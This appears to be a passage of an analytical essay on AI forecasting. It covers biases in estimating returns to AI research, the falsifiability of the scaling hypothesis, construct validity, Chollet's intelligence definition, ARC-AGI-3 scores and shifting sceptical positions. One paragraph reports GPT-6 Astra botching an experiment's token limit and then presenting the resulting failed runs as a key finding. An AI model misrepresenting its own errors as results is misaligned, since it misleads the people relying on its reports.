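Researchers often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency triples in a year while inputs quadruple, r is ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.8. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a bias in this method. Some new algorithms save little compute in small training runs but much more in large ones. A measured gain may therefore depend on compute growth, which would nearly stop during a software-only explosion.

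When a new algorithm has a larger exponent, the compute it saves grows with scale. If the old method's excess loss falls as C^(−g₁) and the new one's as C^(−g₂), the old method needs compute proportional to C^(g₂/g₁) to match a new run that uses compute C. If the exponent rises from 1/6 to 0.18, the saving grows 1.7-fold with every thousandfold increase in compute. The algorithmic gain then depends on compute, so the two are no longer separate factors, as they are in the definition of effective compute.

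Davidson uses invented numbers to show how the size of the bias depends on which scales are compared. Suppose an algorithm reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at the scale where researchers discover it, and by a factor of 4 at a thousand times that scale. Measuring the gain at the larger scale makes its logarithm, and so its contribution to r, about 15 times as large.

Comparing successive models reduces the problem. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the old algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the second model. The apparent efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. For a fairer test, the company runs the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold. The logarithm of the gain is 24% smaller, so an r of 1.2 would fall to about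 0.9, but an r of 2 would stay well above 1. Davidson guesses that companies make frequent comparisons like this and that the bias is therefore small.

### Measured and judged inputs

The AI Futures Project combined this kind of evidence in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All its authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Their probabilities that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They shortened their forecast mainly because of the speed-up at Anthropic. Davidson is less confident than they are that the loop will accelerate.

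| Input to such forecasts | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI success rates on test tasks | Measured, though scoring rules matter |
| Human times for short tasks | Mostly measured |
| Human times for tasks of eight hours or more | Mostly estimated in Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Doubling time | Fitted, and sensitive to the starting year |
| Pace of Anthropic's index | Measured, with a wide interval |
| AI's share of the speed-up | Judged, largely from redacted evidence |
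| Increase in research labour | Inferred from an assumed formula and staff reports |
| Strength of the feedback loop | Judged |
| Horizon needed to replace researchers | Judged |

The required horizon can affect a forecast as much as the trend does. According to the essay on units, the AI Futures Project has extrapolated 80% horizons out to between about 3 and 125 years. If horizons double every 3.6 months, reaching 125 years takes about 19 months longer than reaching 3 years. If they double every 196 days, it takes nearly three years longer.

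Companies could replace some of these judgments with data. Davidson wants them to publish how new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale, which would let outsiders correct estimates of r. Naam wants Anthropic to release figures on its internal work that are as detailed as OpenAI's.

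## Whether these measurements are measurements of general intelligence

The better data that Davidson and Naam want would make forecasts of losses, scores and time horizons more reliable. It would not show that any of these quantities measures general intelligence, which is the last step in the argument from scaling laws. Researchers contest the ideas of both intelligence and generality, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites eleven works that do so, the oldest from 1981.

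### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, divide the belief in scale into two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that the loss on unseen text falls as a power law in compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the loss falls. (Gwern used the same labels for something else, namely two views about how many inventions AI still needs besides scale.)

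They consider the weak hypothesis falsifiable, because a loss that stopped falling would refute it, but uninteresting on its own, because few people would care about the power law if lower loss had no connection with what models can do. They argue that no observation could refute the strong hypothesis, which is the one that matters. If a larger model shows no new ability, a believer can always wait for a still larger one. If it does show one, the believer counts it as a success, although any other new ability would have counted too.

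Rushing and Gomez-Lavin contrast this with cognitive science, where some researchers also call memory or language emergent, meaning that these abilities arise from simple units that lack them. Those researchers try to explain abilities that people are known to have, so their explanations can fail, whereas believers in scale have no comparable list of known abilities to start from.

The weak hypothesis is harder to refute than they suggest, though. A flattening loss contradicts a power law without a floor, but a power law with a floor predicts flattening, and researchers can choose the floor after seeing the data. Only a specific curve, published with all its constants before the training run, can clearly fail. Publishing specific predictions in advance might also make the strong hypothesis easier to refute.

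### Naming the abilities in advance

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register, before training, which abilities they expect at which scale and why. For example, a forecast that a model trained with 10^27 operations will solve half of a given set of problems can turn out wrong. One successful forecast is weak evidence, because some forecasts about a hundred candidate abilities will be right by chance, so the forecaster has to give a probability for each ability and count the forecasts that fail.

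Predicting emergent abilities in advance would answer the charge of unfalsifiability, but only by changing the hypothesis. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use two criteria for an emergent ability, sharpness and unpredictability, which they take from Schaeffer and colleagues. An ability that someone correctly predicted no longer meets the second criterion. The remaining claim is that certain abilities appear at certain scales, which two-stage forecasts of test scores already try to establish.

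A correct forecast may also lead people to credit scale for progress that had another cause. In ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019, the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Base models still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026, although their losses had fallen a long way. Language models first made real progress with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. A forecast that AI would learn to solve such puzzles would have been correct, even though lower pretraining loss was not enough.

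### Does good prediction require understanding?

The strong hypothesis would be easier to accept if there were a reason why lower loss should bring new abilities. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, offered one in an interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote. Sutskever argued that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Gwern's pretraining thesis is a version of the same idea. The full argument needs five premises:

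1. Predicting text is the same task as compressing it. Storing a token to which a model gives probability q takes about −log₂ q bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. At 2.0 nats per token, a million tokens take about 361 kilobytes, and at 1.9 nats they take 343.
2. The regularities in text come from whatever produced it, including events, people's motives and their reasoning.
3. The shortest description of sufficiently varied text contains a model of those causes, because one cause can explain many patterns on the surface.
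4. Training on enough text finds something close to this shortest description.
5. A system that has a model of the causes and uses it to make predictions understands them.

The first premise is a result from information theory, and few people would deny the second. The fourth is much less secure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that its supporters appeal to statistical learning theory. The supporters take this theory to guarantee that a model is simple if it predicts unseen data well. But "simple" there means having a low VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of models can sort into two groups in every possible way. Its definition doesn't involve causes. It also doesn't track the number of parameters, since the curves sin(ωx) have one adjustable parameter, ω, and an infinite VC dimension. Researchers have done little to measure how complex trained language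 models are in this sense.

Critics reply that a model that learns many shallow regularities could reach the same loss as one that models the causes. For example, a text that consists entirely of sums of two-digit numbers can contain only 8,100 different sums, so one model can store every answer in a table while another learns to add. After enough training, both predict every answer and have the same loss, but only the second can add three-digit numbers.

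Defenders can answer that the table is a poor compression once the information needed to build it is counted. Suppose a sender and a receiver train identical models on the sums as they arrive, so the sender transmits only what the models could not yet predict. The length of the whole transmission is the total of the losses during training. If the models memorise, and guess evenly among the 179 possible answers until they have seen a sum, each new sum takes about 5.2 nats to send, and the whole set takes 42,000. If the models work out addition after 100 sums, the total is about 520 nats. No table could hold all the sums that might appear in ordinary text, so a model that has to predict new text also does better with the rule.

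This counter-reply makes the argument more plausible for varied text, but it also shows that the final loss is the wrong measure of understanding. In the example, the loss summed over all of training differs 80-fold, while the final loss is the same.

Evidence from inside the networks is more direct. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work on a language model that plays Othello. Its internal activity represents the state of the board, and this representation influences its moves. They accept that language models sometimes build something like a simulation of what produced their data. The fourth premise is stronger, because it would have to hold for people's motives and for physics as well as for a 64-square board. A low average loss doesn't show which of these a model has captured.

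Some defenders would add that if shallow rules gave the right answer in every new case, nothing would be missing. Someone who thinks understanding depends on how a system reaches its answers will reject this. The two sides would then disagree about the fifth premise, and testing more of the system's answers could not settle the dispute.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure in the population that takes it. A test may therefore be valid for one population and useless for another. For example, a vocabulary test can be a fair guide to intelligence among people who grew up speaking the language, but not for someone who started learning it last month.

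Journalists have reported IQs of 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call such scores effectively meaningless. They cite an analysis that found no sign in language models of the correlations that make an IQ test a measure of general intelligence in people.

Part of this objection has become weaker, because Ilić and Gignac found that models' scores on different benchmarks correlate even more strongly than people's do. But correlation alone doesn't show what the tests have in common. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also argue that tests of whether great apes understand what others are thinking make sense because apes have to cooperate and compete with one another, which gives biologists a reason to expect such an ability and some idea of what it is for. Nobody has a comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for, so nobody knows what would count as success for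 the model.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves offer one reply, which is that things were hot or cold before anyone had a thermometer. Likewise, a lack of valid tests is no evidence that the ability is missing. One could also argue that useful tests don't require a theory first, because early instrument makers got useful thermometers largely by checking them against one another, long before physicists understood heat.

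The second reply is that developers now supply much of the missing account of what a model's abilities are for. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for proving a theorem or passing a software test, so that is what the resulting ability is for. If this is right, tests of ability should be most valid for tasks that training can reward automatically, and least valid for tasks where nobody can write down what would count as success.

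### Having skills and acquiring them

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI-1, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance on tasks is the wrong thing to measure, however many tasks there are. With enough practice or built-in knowledge, a system can reach a high score on any known task. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

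$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}.$$

For example, suppose two systems each score n/(n + h) on a game after n practice attempts, where h is the number of attempts the system needs to reach 50%. One has h = 100 and the other has h = 1.

| | Slow learner (h = 100) | Fast learner (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
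| Practice on each familiar game | 900 attempts | 9 attempts |
| Score on familiar games | 90% | 90% |
| Score on a new game after 9 attempts | 8% | 90% |
| Score on a new game after 99 attempts | 50% | 99% |

Both systems get the same score on a benchmark made of the familiar games. Adding more games doesn't help if the slow learner's developer has the resources to train it on those too. Under a breadth definition, the two systems are equally intelligent until someone invents a new game. Under Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent even before then.

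ARC-AGI-3, the current test in the series, is meant to measure this difference directly. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on an unpublished set of ARC-AGI-3 games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since received two very different scores, depending on the software that connects the model to the game. It scored 62.7% in a standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in a set-up that also keeps its hidden reasoning from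 one request to the next. In the second set-up, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

ARC Prize expected AI to remain less efficient than people, even on games it could finish. This was the kind of advance prediction that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for, and it was wrong. Once the best models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

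Which of the two scores measures Astra's intelligence depends partly on how intelligence is defined. ARC Prize thinks that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, and using one set-up for every company makes comparisons fair. But people who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the second set-up is arguably closer to the human test. The software around the model can help even more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho, which reached 100% on the public games in July 2026. Its language model could have a runnable simulation of each game built and tested. Astra's scores come from unpublished games, so the results aren't directly comparable.

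Efficiency in actions also covers only part of Chollet's denominator. ARC Prize counts what a player does inside a game, but not the text and practice that went into training Astra. A person also brings experience to a new game, but far less than the amount of text in a modern training run. The result is strong evidence that the finished model learns new games efficiently, but it is not evidence that training the model was efficient.

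ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not regard Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the world mostly doesn't. It plans harder tests, possibly of open-ended innovation. These are a reasonable way to find what AI still lacks, but treating the next test as proof that AI is not yet general repeats a problem with the strong hypothesis. The claim that there is some task people can learn and AI can't is no easier to refute than the claim that some larger model will have the ability, unless the sceptic names the task.

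### Three disputes with agreed numbers

We can tell whether people disagree about a number or a concept by asking what they would still dispute if they accepted the same measurements.

Chinchilla's published exponents are so small that halving excess loss takes about 90 times the compute. Two people may accept this figure and still disagree about whether language models are a poor route to intelligence or just one that needs a lot of compute. They disagree because they define intelligence differently. If intelligence is what a finished system can do, the exponent determines how much compute it takes, and a company that can afford the compute gets the intelligence. If intelligence is how little a system needs in order to learn, the exponent looks like a direct measurement of how unintelligent the learner is. But the learner in that case is the training process, while ARC-AGI-3 tests the model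 it produces. A wasteful process may produce an efficient learner, as evolution did when it took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains.

The optimist and the sceptic can agree that one factor accounts for two-thirds of the variance across models and still mean different things by "general". Some people use the word for the range of things a system can do, whether that range comes from one underlying ability or a thousand separately trained skills. Others use it for the source of that range, and they would not call a thousand skills general intelligence if the skills improved together because companies paid for all of them.

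The latest scores can support both readings. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on Epoch AI's index. On mathematics alone, Astra scores a record 170, while on software engineering it scores 164 to Fable's 167. These results could mean that the models have nearly the same general ability with small individual strengths, or that the two companies trained different skills. The overall gap is hardly worth interpreting, because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, already put Fable 5.1 at 166. Training experiments could settle where the factor comes from, but not whether a system with many separately trained skills counts as generally intelligent.

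The argument from short doubling times to general intelligence assumes that longer tasks need more intelligence. Two people can accept that time horizons double every 3.6 months and still disagree about what this shows. One may think that general intelligence is approaching quickly, because a month-long project demands planning and judgment that no short task requires, while the other sees growing reliability, because most long tasks in a test suite are many short tasks in a row. The time a task takes a person can't settle this, because a task can take long for either reason. Copying out a telephone directory takes weeks and very little thought, while the idea that solves a research problem may take a minute. To reach agreement, the two would first have to say which long tasks count, and those who care most about judgment will pick tasks that are hard to score automatically.

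These disputes are about more than words, because each concept leads to different expectations about tasks that nobody has tested yet, and some of those expectations can be checked. But more precise exponents, factors or doubling times would not settle the disputes.

### Does the name matter?

Many forecasters and officials would reply that they don't need to know whether a measured capability amounts to general intelligence, because systems cause harm or bring benefits through what they do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the maximum score for the model on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and people who defend computer networks have to prepare for that whether or not they consider the model intelligent. A forecast of when AI will do a given job can also be right or wrong without any definition of AGI.

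The reactions to Astra support this view. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports the same 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and adds that "Greg", evidently OpenAI's Greg Brockman, says AGI is here. ARC Prize, which ran the test, declines to call the model AGI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". These people hardly disagree about what the models can do, but they would disagree about whether a law that takes effect when AGI arrives is now in force.

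Policy should refer to specific capabilities where it can, but forecasters still need the concept of general intelligence because they have rarely measured the capability they care about. They measure something else and infer that capability from it, and the assumption that one general ability lies behind both justifies the inference. If the test lacks construct validity, the inference fails, whatever the ability is called.

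The record of 2026 contains successes and failures of this kind side by side:

| Test | Result | How graders judge success |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics problems | GPT-6 Astra: 98% | Definite answers |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% | The game registers success |
| Epoch AI's own work | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% of requirements met | Staff grade by hand |
| Remote Labor Index, real freelance projects | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% of projects | People compare with a professional's work |

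The mathematical results go beyond tests. OpenAI reports that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems, and another of its models has produced hundreds of new mathematics papers. Recall of known answers cannot explain these results. Anyone who argued in 2024 that language models would never do original intellectual work was wrong.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks, which came from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The index was therefore a poor guide to how useful the two models would be for this work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the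 main findings.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a clearer example of such failures, from an earlier round. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A mathematician would call this an elementary mistake, but there was no checker to reject it.

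The standard is strict because a task counts as automated only if the output meets every requirement, and people's first drafts often need revision too. Hong and colleagues also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes a result of zero on the rest less surprising. In the November round, however, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

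AI is also improving at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs, on which AI does at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rise from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Fable 5, which is older than the models in Epoch's latest test. Part of the gain came from better supporting software.

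A person who could solve such mathematics problems could probably also notice a faulty experiment. This expectation is based on how abilities go together in people, and the 2026 record shows that it is unreliable for AI. One can conclude that these systems lack general intelligence, or that general intelligence can be much more uneven than it is in people. Either way, it would be a mistake to predict their performance in one field from another without checking.

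### Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 to 2026

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have changed their sceptical position as these numbers have come in. In their essay *AI scaling myths* (2024), they argued that scaling laws describe only how well models predict text and do not predict the emergence of the abilities users care about. They also thought high-quality training text was running short, and saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

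The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. The paper focuses less on whether capabilities will grow. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and were still "normal" in the paper's sense, and contrasts this view with utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI almost as a separate species.

By November 2026, their position had changed again. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities do. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless someone reforms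 them.

The 2024 objection was to early steps in the argument from scaling laws, namely extrapolating the fitted curve to larger models and inferring abilities from loss. The 2026 objection starts from rapid progress in abilities and concerns what can be concluded from them. Events have not clearly refuted the 2024 objection, because developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so nobody has tested what scaling "alone" would have done. People also still disagree about what would count as AGI. The 2024 objection is therefore about as hard to refute as the strong scaling hypothesis it opposed.

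Kapoor and colleagues now also make a claim that is easier to test, that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. The table above suggests that the gap is real, but whether it is growing depends on the measure. The best mathematics score is already 98%, so it can rise by at most two points. If open-ended scores rise by more than that, the gap in percentage points will shrink, even if models keep getting much better at mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this problem in their own test by having AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and asking experts to review the papers. The reviewers rejected the first papers, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.
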